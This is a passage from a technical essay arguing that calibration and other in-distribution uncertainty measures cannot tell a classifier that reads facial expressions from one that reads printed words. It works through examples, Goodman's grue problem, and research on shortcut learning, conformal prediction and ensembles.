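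The factor could differ from 1 if training tended to pair certain rules with certain concepts. For example, if text readers were usually overconfident and expression readers were not, a high ECE would be some evidence of a text reader. But to discover this tendency, researchers would need a collection of networks whose concepts they had already identified by some means other than in-distribution scores, such as tests on cross-type pictures.

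Calibration is in fact open to every feature, including useless ones. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that a classifier f is perfectly calibrated if and only if there is some function k of the input for which

f(x) = E[Y | k(X) = k(x)].

In words, f groups the inputs by some feature k and gives each input the average label of its group. If f is calibrated, it has this form with k equal to f itself. Conversely, if f has this form, pooling the groups that receive the same output leaves their average label equal to that output, so f is calibrated.

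The feature k can be anything. If k is the colour of the top left pixel, the classifier is calibrated but probably close to the base-rate predictor. Accuracy and the Brier score would penalise it, because the pixel is a poor predictor of the label. If k is the word, the result is a calibrated text reader, and if k is the expression, it is a calibrated expression reader. Under perfect confounding, the word and the expression sort the training pictures into the same two groups, so accuracy and the Brier score cannot distinguish these two classifiers either.

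### A worked example

Suppose half the faces smile and the labels follow the expression, except that an annotator mislabels 5% of the pictures at random. The two classifiers are matched, with g(1) = 0.95 and g(0) = 0.05, so each gives a probability of 0.95 to the label its concept indicates.

On pictures from the training distribution, word and expression agree, and the indicated label is correct 95% of the time. Both classifiers have an accuracy of 0.95. Every prediction has a confidence of 0.95, so all of them fall in one bin, and

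ECE = |0.95 − 0.95| = 0.

A correct prediction has a squared error of (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025, so

Brier score = 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.002375 + 0.045125 = 0.0475.

Now take a new collection in which half the pictures are cross-type and the labels still follow the expression with 5% errors. The expression reader is right as often as before, and its scores don't change. The text reader is still right about 95% of the ordinary pictures. On a cross-type picture, the word indicates the opposite of the expression, so the text reader is right only when the annotator made a mistake, which is 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

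0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50.

Its confidence is still 0.95 for every picture, and so

ECE = |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.45,

Brier score = 0.50 × 0.0025 + 0.50 × 0.9025 = 0.4525.

| Pictures | Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | Expression reader | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| Training distribution | Text reader | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
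| Half cross-type | Expression reader | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| Half cross-type | Text reader | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 1.524 |

A program that answered 0.5 for every picture would have a Brier score of 0.25, so on the new collection the text reader does worse than a program that ignores its input.

The size of the drop depends on the share of cross-type pictures, which Daniels and colleagues call the mix rate. With a mix rate of m, the text reader's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.90m, its ECE is 0.90m and its Brier score is 0.0475 + 0.81m. At a mix rate of 10%, its accuracy would be 0.86 and its ECE 0.09. An engineer might easily mistake this for a model's ordinary decline over time. On cross-type pictures alone, the text reader's confidence would still be 95%, but its answers would be wrong 95% of the time.

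If the makers wanted a program that reads words, the correct labels for the cross-type pictures would match the word, and the last two rows of the table would swap.

### Labels with errors

The example's labels contain errors, but the argument still holds because it depends on the confounding between the two concepts. Daniels and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the labels match the intended concept perfectly on the training distribution. In that case, the best g under log loss gives probabilities of 1 and 0, so both readers are always right and always certain.

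Label errors make calibration a more demanding test, because a classifier has to learn the right level of confidence. An expression reader that reports 0.95 has learned how often the annotator errs. A text reader can learn this just as well without the intended concept, because the annotator's error rate is also 5% among pictures with the word HAPPY.

The errors could also be systematic. For example, the annotator might mislabel blurred pictures more often than sharp ones. The two matched classifiers might then be less well calibrated on blurred pictures, but both would be worse by the same amount.

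### Recalibration changes g

Recalibration usually applies a further function h to a classifier's output. A classifier that reads the expression then outputs h(g(c(x))) instead of g(c(x)), so it has a new rule g for the same concept. The same is true when h is applied to a classifier that reads the text.

A text reader that gives 0.99 to the label its word indicates and is right 95% of the time is overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds of each probability by a constant T. The log-odds of 0.99 are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595 and those of 0.95 are 2.944, so T = 4.595/2.944 = 1.56 turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.01 into 0.05. The ECE on the training distribution falls from 0.04 to 0. An expression reader with the same fault would need the same T. On the collection with 50% cross-type pictures, the text reader's accuracy is 0.50 before and after scaling, and its ECE only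 falls from 0.49 to 0.45.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, study this kind of recalibration for language models that grade answers by outputting the probability that each is correct. They prove that a map calibrated on one task can have a calibration error of either 0 or 1/2 on another, even with the same score distribution and the same change in the share of correct answers. Suppose a grader gives 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the other half, and is calibrated on its original task, so 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. On one new task these frequencies are the same, and the error is 0. On another they are reversed, so the error is |0.75 − 0.25| = 1/2. The share of correct answers is 50% on all three tasks.

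Recalibration may not carry over to other kinds of shift either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports results for image models that were recalibrated with temperature scaling on clear Earth-observation pictures and tested on pictures with synthetic cloud. At the third level of cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on Earth-observation pictures, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe shifts, recalibrated models can be worse calibrated than the originals. These results show the limits of recalibration in general, but they don't test the argument about concepts, because cloud degrades a picture without making two concepts conflict.

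One recent method appears to contradict the claim that recalibration leaves the concept alone. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, and a network can learn to look for the drain. Kina and Petersen measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. For images in which drain and disease disagreed, this figure was only 0.23, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. After recalibration it was 0.73. (For images in which they agreed, it fell from 0.995 to 0.73.)

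Their procedure recalibrates images with and without a drain separately, so its map depends on both the network's output and whether a drain is present. A map of the output alone could not do this. A strictly increasing one, such as temperature scaling, keeps all the scores in the same order, so it cannot change this measure, which depends only on the order. The procedure also needs images that show a drain without the disease or the disease without a drain. In their training data, a quarter of the images with the disease showed no drain, so the two were not perfectly confounded.

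Applied to the faces, with the word in place of the drain, the method gives no help. Kina and Petersen adjust each group's probabilities to what they would be if the label were equally common in every group. To move a probability p from a group where the label has frequency π to one where it has frequency 1/2, their formula gives

(p/π) / (p/π + (1 − p)/(1 − π)).

In the worked example, pictures with HAPPY have p = π = 0.95, and pictures with SAD have p = π = 0.05. The formula gives 0.5 in both cases, so both matched classifiers would answer 0.5 for every picture from the training distribution.

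### The ε-optimal set

Lee and colleagues make a closely related point about predictions. Let F be the set of functions that a training procedure can choose from, each of which assigns a label to every input. For a distribution p, let L_p(f) be the risk of f, its average loss on inputs from p. The ε-optimal set is

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }.

When ε is small, the set contains every available function that does nearly as well as possible. Lee and colleagues remark that members of this set make nearly identical predictions on data from the training distribution, whether training examples or held-out ones, so those predictions cannot distinguish between them. If the loss is the error rate and there are two labels, each function is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs. Two functions can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most a share 2ε. When the rival concept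 fits the labels perfectly, a classifier that follows it belongs to the set even for ε = 0.

The functions in this definition output labels, so the remark doesn't settle whether confidence could show which concept a classifier learned when its predictions can't. Two classifiers could give every picture the same label, one with a confidence of 0.51 and the other with 0.99, and a calibration score would distinguish them. The argument from matched classifiers shows that this difference doesn't identify the concept. For each way g of assigning confidence, there is both an expression reader and a text reader with identical probabilities on the training distribution, so a difference in confidence reveals only a difference in g.

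Matched classifiers also agree exactly, however noisy the labels are. With 5% random errors, no classifier has an expected error rate below 0.05, so the ε-optimal set is empty for any smaller ε. At ε = 0.05, the general bound guarantees agreement on only 90% of inputs, but matched classifiers agree on all of them. They don't have to be accurate, either. An expression reader with g(1) = 0.60 and g(0) = 0.55 classifies every picture as happy and is wrong half the time, and a text reader with the same two values scores just as poorly.

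## Whether the argument proves too much

The text reader is one of a vast number of rules that agree with the expression reader on the training distribution. A rule can label a picture that the distribution never produces either happy or sad without affecting that agreement, so 20 such pictures alone allow 2²⁰ rules, or more than a million. Most of these rules are absurd, such as one that reads expressions correctly everywhere except on 7 of the 20 pictures, chosen at random.

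Any body of data leaves some cases unobserved, and endlessly many rules fit the observed cases but differ on the rest. If two of these rules assign the same probabilities on the training distribution, they are equally well calibrated there. If the argument applies to all such rules, one could object that it is only general scepticism about induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. It would then have nothing particular to do with classifiers, and engineers could ignore it as they ignore other sceptical arguments.

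### Green and grue

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who lectured on it in London in 1953. For some future time t, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two predicates lead to different predictions for an emerald that someone first examines after t, because that emerald is grue only if it is blue.

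Before each examination, one forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 that the next emerald will be green, and another gives 0.95 that it will be grue. Up to time t both are right every time, and their records don't distinguish them. Each has a Brier score of 0.0025 and is slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.05. If emeralds are still green after t, the first forecaster's squared error stays at 0.0025, while the second's rises to 0.9025 because "grue" now means blue.

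Green and grue are perfectly confounded if the support is the set of stones examined before t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a gemologist's notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, and that anyone could define infinitely many more predicates like grue. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983 edition), Goodman concludes that it is pointless to say good predictions follow past regularities without saying which ones: "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere."

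The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this is not a reason to reject it as artificial and use "green" instead, because which predicate's definition mentions a time depends on the language. Goodman made this point with a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

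### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution is to look at which predicates people have used before. People have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and conflict about new cases, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible, meaning that people may extend it to new cases, if it meets all of these conditions:

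- It has some positive cases and no negative ones.
- Some of its cases are still undecided.
- Better entrenched hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it.

This solution relies on the history of a language as well as on the emeralds. Goodman accepted that, and wrote that "the roots of inductive validity are to be found in our use of language". Hatef (2024) objects in *Projectibility and Science* that whether an inference is proper then depends on the language it is made in, which puts the reliability of inductive knowledge in doubt.

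The philosopher W. V. Quine looked to similarity instead. Two green emeralds seem more alike than a green one and a blue one, and people expect new cases to resemble old ones. Green things form a natural kind, a group whose members belong together, and grue things do not. Quine argued that this sense of similarity works because it is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection" (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Animals whose expectations fitted the world did better. Quine added that people's standards of similarity change as they grow up, and that science later replaces them with standards based on its theories.

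Quine's answer relies on facts about human minds and their evolution. Other philosophers hold that some predicates match the structure of the world and that we will learn which ones through science. Hatef points out that this is circular, because science relies on inductive inference and so already requires a way to tell good predicates from bad ones. Hatef proposes to avoid the circularity by defending the reality of scientific kinds with philosophical arguments, provided these do not depend on induction.

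Neither entrenchment nor similarity settles the case of the faces. "Smiling" and "has the word HAPPY on it" are both ordinary, well-entrenched descriptions. The hypotheses that all smiling faces belong in the happy class and that all pictures with SAD on them belong in the sad class fit the labelled data equally well. They conflict over a smiling face with SAD on it, and neither overrides the other. Goodman called such hypotheses "nonprojectible", meaning that the evidence and the language together do not favour either one.

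Goodman asked which prediction about emeralds people should accept, whereas the question about a classifier is which rule a particular network already follows. The network may follow a rule that no person would have chosen. Human vocabulary and evolution don't determine what a network with random starting parameters will learn from pixels.

### Rivals that training might select

The objection is correct that the proof covers absurd rivals. Suppose a classifier reads expressions but gives the opposite answer whenever the first hundred pixels form a certain pattern, which no training picture contains. It would have the same calibration on the training distribution as a matched classifier that always reads expressions, and no other in-distribution score could rule it out either.

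The argument doesn't lead to general scepticism, because it limits only what one kind of evidence can show. Nobody can examine an emerald after t until t has passed, but anyone can write SAD on a smiling face today and see how the classifier labels it. Engineers may also know something about which rules training tends to produce. Before seeing any scores, they could reasonably give all the absurd rules together a very small probability and the text reader a large one. Calibration on the training distribution changes neither probability. This hardly matters for the absurd rules, which were already improbable, but it matters a great deal for the text reader, whose probability is still large.

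The argument matters in practice when the learning method might plausibly select the rival concept. Researchers have studied which features learning methods select, but mostly with features that are strongly correlated rather than perfectly confounded.

### Predictivity and availability

How much a network relies on a feature may depend on how easily it can extract the feature from the input, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these two properties, calling the first availability and the second predictivity.

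The researchers built artificial data with two features, each a number whose sign matched the label with a chosen probability, such as 0.9. To make an input, they multiplied each feature by its own constant and its own random direction, a list of 100 numbers, and added the two results. A larger constant made a feature more available without changing how much information it carried about the label. They tested which feature a trained network used on a grid of 900 combinations of feature values, including many on which the two signs disagreed, and compared its answers with those of the statistically optimal classifier.

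When both features matched the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied too much on the more available feature even if it was the worse predictor. This happened, for example, when that feature's constant was 64 times as large as the other's and it matched the label 85% of the time, against 90% for the other. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

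The features in these experiments were far from perfectly confounded. The researchers set the correlation between them to 0.6 within each class. When each feature predicts the label with 90% accuracy, their signs disagree on about 12% of inputs, so the training data contained many examples that could have corrected the bias.

In pictures, size can make a feature more available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used the colour of each shape as a feature. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. The researchers suggest that this may be why image classifiers often use the background, which usually fills more of a picture than the object does. If the word on a HappyFaces picture is larger and bolder than the mouth, the same tendency would favour a classifier that reads the word.

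Hermann and colleagues also explained the bias theoretically, by proving that it is absent in two-layer linear networks and present in two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof treats a very wide network as a fixed function called a kernel, so it doesn't account for the features a network learns during training.

### A theorem about training

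LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) later studied the training process itself in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyzed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch.

In their model, an input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, each of which is 1 or −1. The correct label is

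y = −x₁x₂,

so it is 1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are the same. This is the "exclusive or" function, XOR. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is any help alone, because each is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the label. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of inputs and is the opposite in the remaining share λ. All the other numbers are random. A network can use x₃ directly but has to combine x₁ and x₂, so the shortcut is the simpler of the two features.

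LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when λ is much smaller than 1/log d, a two-layer ReLU network gives almost the same answers as a rule that uses only x₃. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where x₃ equals the label and 0% on inputs where it does not. This happens even with enough training data for such a network to learn XOR if x₃ were uninformative.

The proof divides training into phases. The shortcut's influence first grows exponentially and overtakes everything else. The network then labels most inputs correctly by a growing margin, and correct answers with large margins contribute little to further learning. The size of an example's contribution is proportional to

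1 / (1 + e^γ),

where γ measures how strongly the network favours the right label. At γ = 0 this is 0.5, and at γ = 5 it is about 0.007. By the time the network could begin to learn XOR, most of the examples have almost stopped changing its parameters.

The theorem covers correlations very close to perfect confounding, which corresponds to λ = 0. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that λ is above zero but set no minimum, so it can be small enough that a training run would almost certainly contain no input on which x₃ and the label differ. Training would then proceed exactly as it does under perfect confounding. A network that had learned XOR could have the same in-distribution scores as one that uses x₃, but the theorem implies that training is far more likely to produce the one that uses x₃.

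The result is less clear when the correlation is weaker. If λ stays fixed as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too. It keeps the shortcut, and separate groups of units handle the two features. The theorem is also about small networks and one artificial task, so it doesn't give the probability that a large image classifier would learn to read the text on the faces.

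### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The kind of classifier can also affect which features it uses. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the distribution of inputs in each class, p(x | y), and then uses Bayes' rule to work out which class a new input probably came from.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) expected generative classifiers to rely less on shortcuts than discriminative ones. A discriminative classifier can label most of the training data from a shortcut alone, and its loss is then so low that it learns little more. A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it still has more to learn after it has learned the shortcut. They tested this on five standard datasets, using a language model for one dataset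 of online comments and models that learn to remove noise from images for the rest. They trained every model from scratch and chose its settings by accuracy on the training distribution.

The table compares their generative classifiers with ordinary discriminative ones. The last two columns give accuracy on the hardest test for each dataset. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, this is the group of inputs with the lowest accuracy; for Camelyon, it is tissue images from a new hospital; and for FMoW, it is the region with the lowest accuracy in satellite pictures from a different period.

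| Dataset | Discriminative, training distribution | Generative, training distribution | Discriminative, hardest test | Generative, hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five hard tests. On CelebA and CivilComments they had lower accuracy on the training distribution, so an engineer who chose by that accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the hardest group.

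These correlations were strong but imperfect. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures are exceptions. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, there are a few blond men. Li and colleagues think generative classifiers give more weight to features that agree with the label more consistently. The exceptions make the intended feature more consistent than the shortcut. Under perfect confounding there are no exceptions, so the intended feature loses this advantage.

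A small calculation shows what could happen instead. Suppose a generative classifier represents the expression and the word by one number each. Both numbers average 1 in the happy class and −1 in the sad class, and the classifier models them as independent normal variables with variances v_c for the expression and v_s for the word. If the classes are equally common, its log-odds for "happy" are

2x_c / v_c + 2x_s / v_s,

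where x_c and x_s are the two numbers for a given picture. For a smiling face with SAD, x_c = 1 and x_s = −1, which gives 2/v_c − 2/v_s. The classifier follows whichever feature varies less within a class. With v_c = 0.5 and v_s = 0.1 the log-odds are 4 − 20 = −16, and the classifier is almost certain that the face is sad. Printed words probably vary less than smiles do, so a generative classifier might well read the text.

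Li and colleagues found the same preference for features with low variance when they compared the two kinds of classifier on normally distributed data. Which kind did better depended on how strong the shortcut was and how noisy the other features were.

### What an engineer can know beforehand

An engineer could use these findings before training a network on the faces. The size of the word, the simplicity of the two features and the choice between a discriminative and a generative classifier all affect which concept the network is likely to learn, so they set the prior odds in Bayes' rule. A calibration score leaves those odds unchanged unless networks that learn the smile tend to differ in confidence on the training distribution from networks that learn the word, for example because smiles vary in clarity more than printed words do.

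## Finer measures of uncertainty on the same data

Accuracy and calibration scores each reduce a classifier's results to a single number, and two classifiers can share that number while differing in detail. Some finer measures check calibration within small groups of inputs, some replace a single label with a set of labels, and some separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from randomness in the outcome. Under premise 3, a measure may use only inputs from the training distribution, the classifier's outputs on them, and their labels. Any measure within this limit gives matched classifiers the same result, but some newer measures change what a classifier outputs or how many labels each input has, so they need separate treatment.

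### Multicalibration

Calibration over a whole group can hide errors within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the group but too low for the members who are likely to repay.

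Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap. A typical collection contains every group that some simple program, such as a small decision tree, can pick out from the input. Let p*(x) be the true probability that input x has the label 1. A predictor f is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every value v that f outputs on S,

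| E[p*(X) | X ∈ S, f(X) = v] − v | ≤ α.

(The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.)

Calibration on the group "smiling faces with SAD" cannot be checked on the training distribution, because under perfect confounding this group has probability zero and the conditional average in the definition has no value. A check on such pictures would catch a text reader. In the worked example with 5% label errors, the text reader would give them a probability of 0.05 for "happy", while 95% of them would have that label.

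Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exclude such groups from their guarantees by assuming that each group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. Their bound on the number of labelled examples their algorithm needs is proportional to 1/γ^(3/2), so it grows a thousandfold if the smallest group shrinks from 1% of the population to 0.01%, and it is infinite at γ = 0. When a few cross-type pictures occur, multicalibration can in principle detect a text reader.

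A richer collection of groups doesn't help under perfect confounding. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues remark that the true probabilities p* are multicalibrated for every collection. In the worked example, p*(x) is 0.95 for smiling faces and 0.05 for the others, and both matched classifiers output these values on the support. The text reader is therefore perfectly multicalibrated on the training distribution for every collection of groups.

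### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and controls how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the theory, including a common version called split conformal prediction. An engineer takes a trained classifier and a fresh set of labelled examples, called the calibration set, and follows three steps:

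1. Compute a nonconformity score for each example, which is high when the classifier gave the true label a low probability. One simple choice is 1 minus that probability.
2. Find a threshold such that a share of about 1 − α of the scores are at or below it. For α = 0.1, the share is 90%.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The conformal prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the classifier is. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over new inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that it does not constrain how coverage varies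 between them, so a method can cover 90% of cases overall while systematically failing on an unfamiliar kind of input.

For the matched classifiers in the worked example, the score is 0.05 for 95% of the calibration pictures and 0.95 for the mislabelled 5%. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, so each set contains one label, and 95% of the sets contain the correct one. With α = 0.02, the threshold is 0.95, so every set contains both "happy" and "sad" and therefore includes the correct label. For either α, the text reader and the expression reader produce the same set for every picture in the support.

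For a picture of a smiling face with the word SAD, the text reader produces the set {sad} at α = 0.1. If the labels follow the expression, this set is probably wrong, but the error cannot be detected from its size, because the sets for ordinary pictures also contain one label.

Some methods extend the guarantee to new distributions. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to those with a bounded density ratio, meaning that no case is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. Cross-type pictures have probability zero in training, so the ratio is infinite if the new distribution gives them any positive probability.

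Coverage on data from one period can be a poor guide to coverage on later data. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Chorok Lee (2026) trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020. Lee then used half of the records from February to July 2020 to set thresholds aimed at 90% coverage. Coverage on the other half ranged from 83.6% to 99.9%, depending on the task. On records from after July 2020, it ranged from 12% to 100%.

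The drop in coverage tended to be larger for classifiers that depended heavily on one feature. In the worst case, the most important feature accounted for 54.2% of the total importance, and coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points. Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the drop was 0.83, although one classifier with a share of 42.6% lost only 0.1 points. The relationship was much weaker for neural networks, with a correlation of 0.43. Lee measured importance with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features. SHAP requires the model itself as well as its outputs, so premise 3 excludes it.

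Lee's results are only indirectly relevant to confounded concepts. The classifiers that failed badly relied on transaction identifiers, and almost none of the training identifiers appeared in the later records. Those records therefore contained new values of a feature, whereas a smiling face with SAD is a new combination of familiar values.

### Ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty. Engineers average the members' predictions and treat the disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome.

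A standard formula separates the two. Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities that M members give to "happy", and let p̄ be their average. The entropy of a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. The total uncertainty is H(p̄), the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference:

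H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

This difference is zero when all members give the same probability, and largest when half of them give a probability of 1 and the other half give 0.

Different starting parameters might lead some networks to learn the smile and others the word. Suppose an ensemble contains two expression readers and a matched text reader. For a smiling face with HAPPY, all three give 0.95, so the epistemic part is zero. For a smiling face with SAD, they give 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The average prediction is 0.65, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The members' average entropy is 0.286 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.648 bits. The difference in concepts affects the members' predictions only outside the support.

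An ensemble of three matched text readers would also have no epistemic uncertainty on the training distribution, and it would have none on cross-type pictures either. This could easily happen. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that disagreement within a deep ensemble arises only from randomness in training. If training leads to the word from almost every starting point, the members will agree. (Some methods train the members to disagree, but they need inputs on which disagreement is possible.)

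*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects. The ensemble members had different parameters but computed nearly the same function. They continued to agree on shifted data, where their errors grew and the ensemble should have been more uncertain.

A shortcut can also distort the uncertainty of a single model. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. In the simplest case, each input was a pair of numbers. The first determined the label, and the second was strongly correlated with the first. Most training points therefore lay near a diagonal line, and the classifier learned a tilted boundary that depended on both numbers. It was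 confidently wrong over a large region away from the diagonal. The points it was least sure of were mostly ones it already classified correctly, so it learned little from having them labeled.

### An experiment with coloured digits

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested how shortcuts affect disagreement within an ensemble. They trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, grouped into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In one version they coloured entire images red, green or blue according to class, and in another they coloured only a single pixel in the top left corner. They applied the colour to 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, colour and class were perfectly confounded.

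They trained ensembles of three small networks and averaged the results over three runs. They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data and belonging to none of the three classes.

When 95% or 100% of the training images were fully coloured, the members disagreed almost as much as possible, and each gave its own answer a probability close to 1. For example, one network might put a zero in the first class, another in the second and the last in the third. When the training images had no colour, both confidence and disagreement varied widely between zeros, and few zeros produced full disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues describe full disagreement on almost all test images when colour was a perfect cue, but their plots show only the least confident 20% of predictions.

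The single pixel had a weaker effect. When half of the training images contained the pixel, the results resembled those without a shortcut. When all of them did, the ensemble members disagreed at first, then began to agree again as training continued. Full-image colour still produced strong disagreement in larger ensembles of five networks.

Ensembles trained without a shortcut correctly classified 97% of uncoloured digits from the three training classes. Accuracy was 95% when half of the training images were fully coloured, 67% when 95% were, and 41% when all were. Guessing would give about 33%, so the ensembles trained on perfectly confounded data had learned little about the shapes of the digits.

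Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the members disagree because they learned conflicting rules, and that at most one of these rules can be true, so the others must reflect spurious patterns. But three networks that all relied on colour might also disagree about an uncoloured zero, because without colour, their random starting parameters might lead each to a different class. Such disagreement wouldn't show that the members had learned different concepts.

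All of this disagreement appeared on unfamiliar images. The training data contained no zeros, so an uncoloured zero is outside the support of the training distribution at every shortcut strength. Wimmer and colleagues also plotted disagreement for uncoloured digits from the training classes, which they call in-distribution test data. Disagreement on these digits was generally weaker than on the zeros, but still high when all the training images had been coloured. In that case, these digits were also outside the support, because the training distribution could not produce an uncoloured image.

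Unlike an uncoloured zero, a red 8 would be a cross-type input, since its colour indicates the class 1 to 3 and its shape the class 7 to 9. Three networks that relied on colour would all classify it as 1 to 3, and their agreement would make the ensemble look certain. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that shortcut learning can occur without any conflict if all members settle on the same shortcut, and that ambiguous or contradictory data might cause disagreement without a shortcut.

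### Higher-order calibration

A prediction of 50% can describe two different situations. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, imagine a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group might be truly ambiguous, in which case the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or half of the scans might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart, in which case the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. The model is calibrated in both cases, because half of the labels are positive.

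If each scan has one label and no scan appears twice, the labels can't show which situation is the real one. Two independent labels per scan, for example from two doctors, can:

| Labels from two doctors | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly positive, half clearly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |

A single probability can't express the difference. A higher-order predictor instead outputs a mixture, a probability distribution over the possible values of p*(x). The right mixture puts all its weight on 0.5 for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the clear scans that the model can't tell apart. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a given mixture, the true probabilities p*(x) have exactly that distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that such a predictor's estimate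 of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those inputs.

Nobody observes p*(x) directly, so kth-order calibration uses k independent labels per input. With k = 1 it is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches the full version, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For some measures of randomness, two labels are enough. If a label is positive with probability p, two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of scans on which the doctors differ therefore estimates the average of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for the ambiguous scans and 0 for the clear ones. The method cannot work for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient survives.

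### Why repeated labels do not separate the concepts

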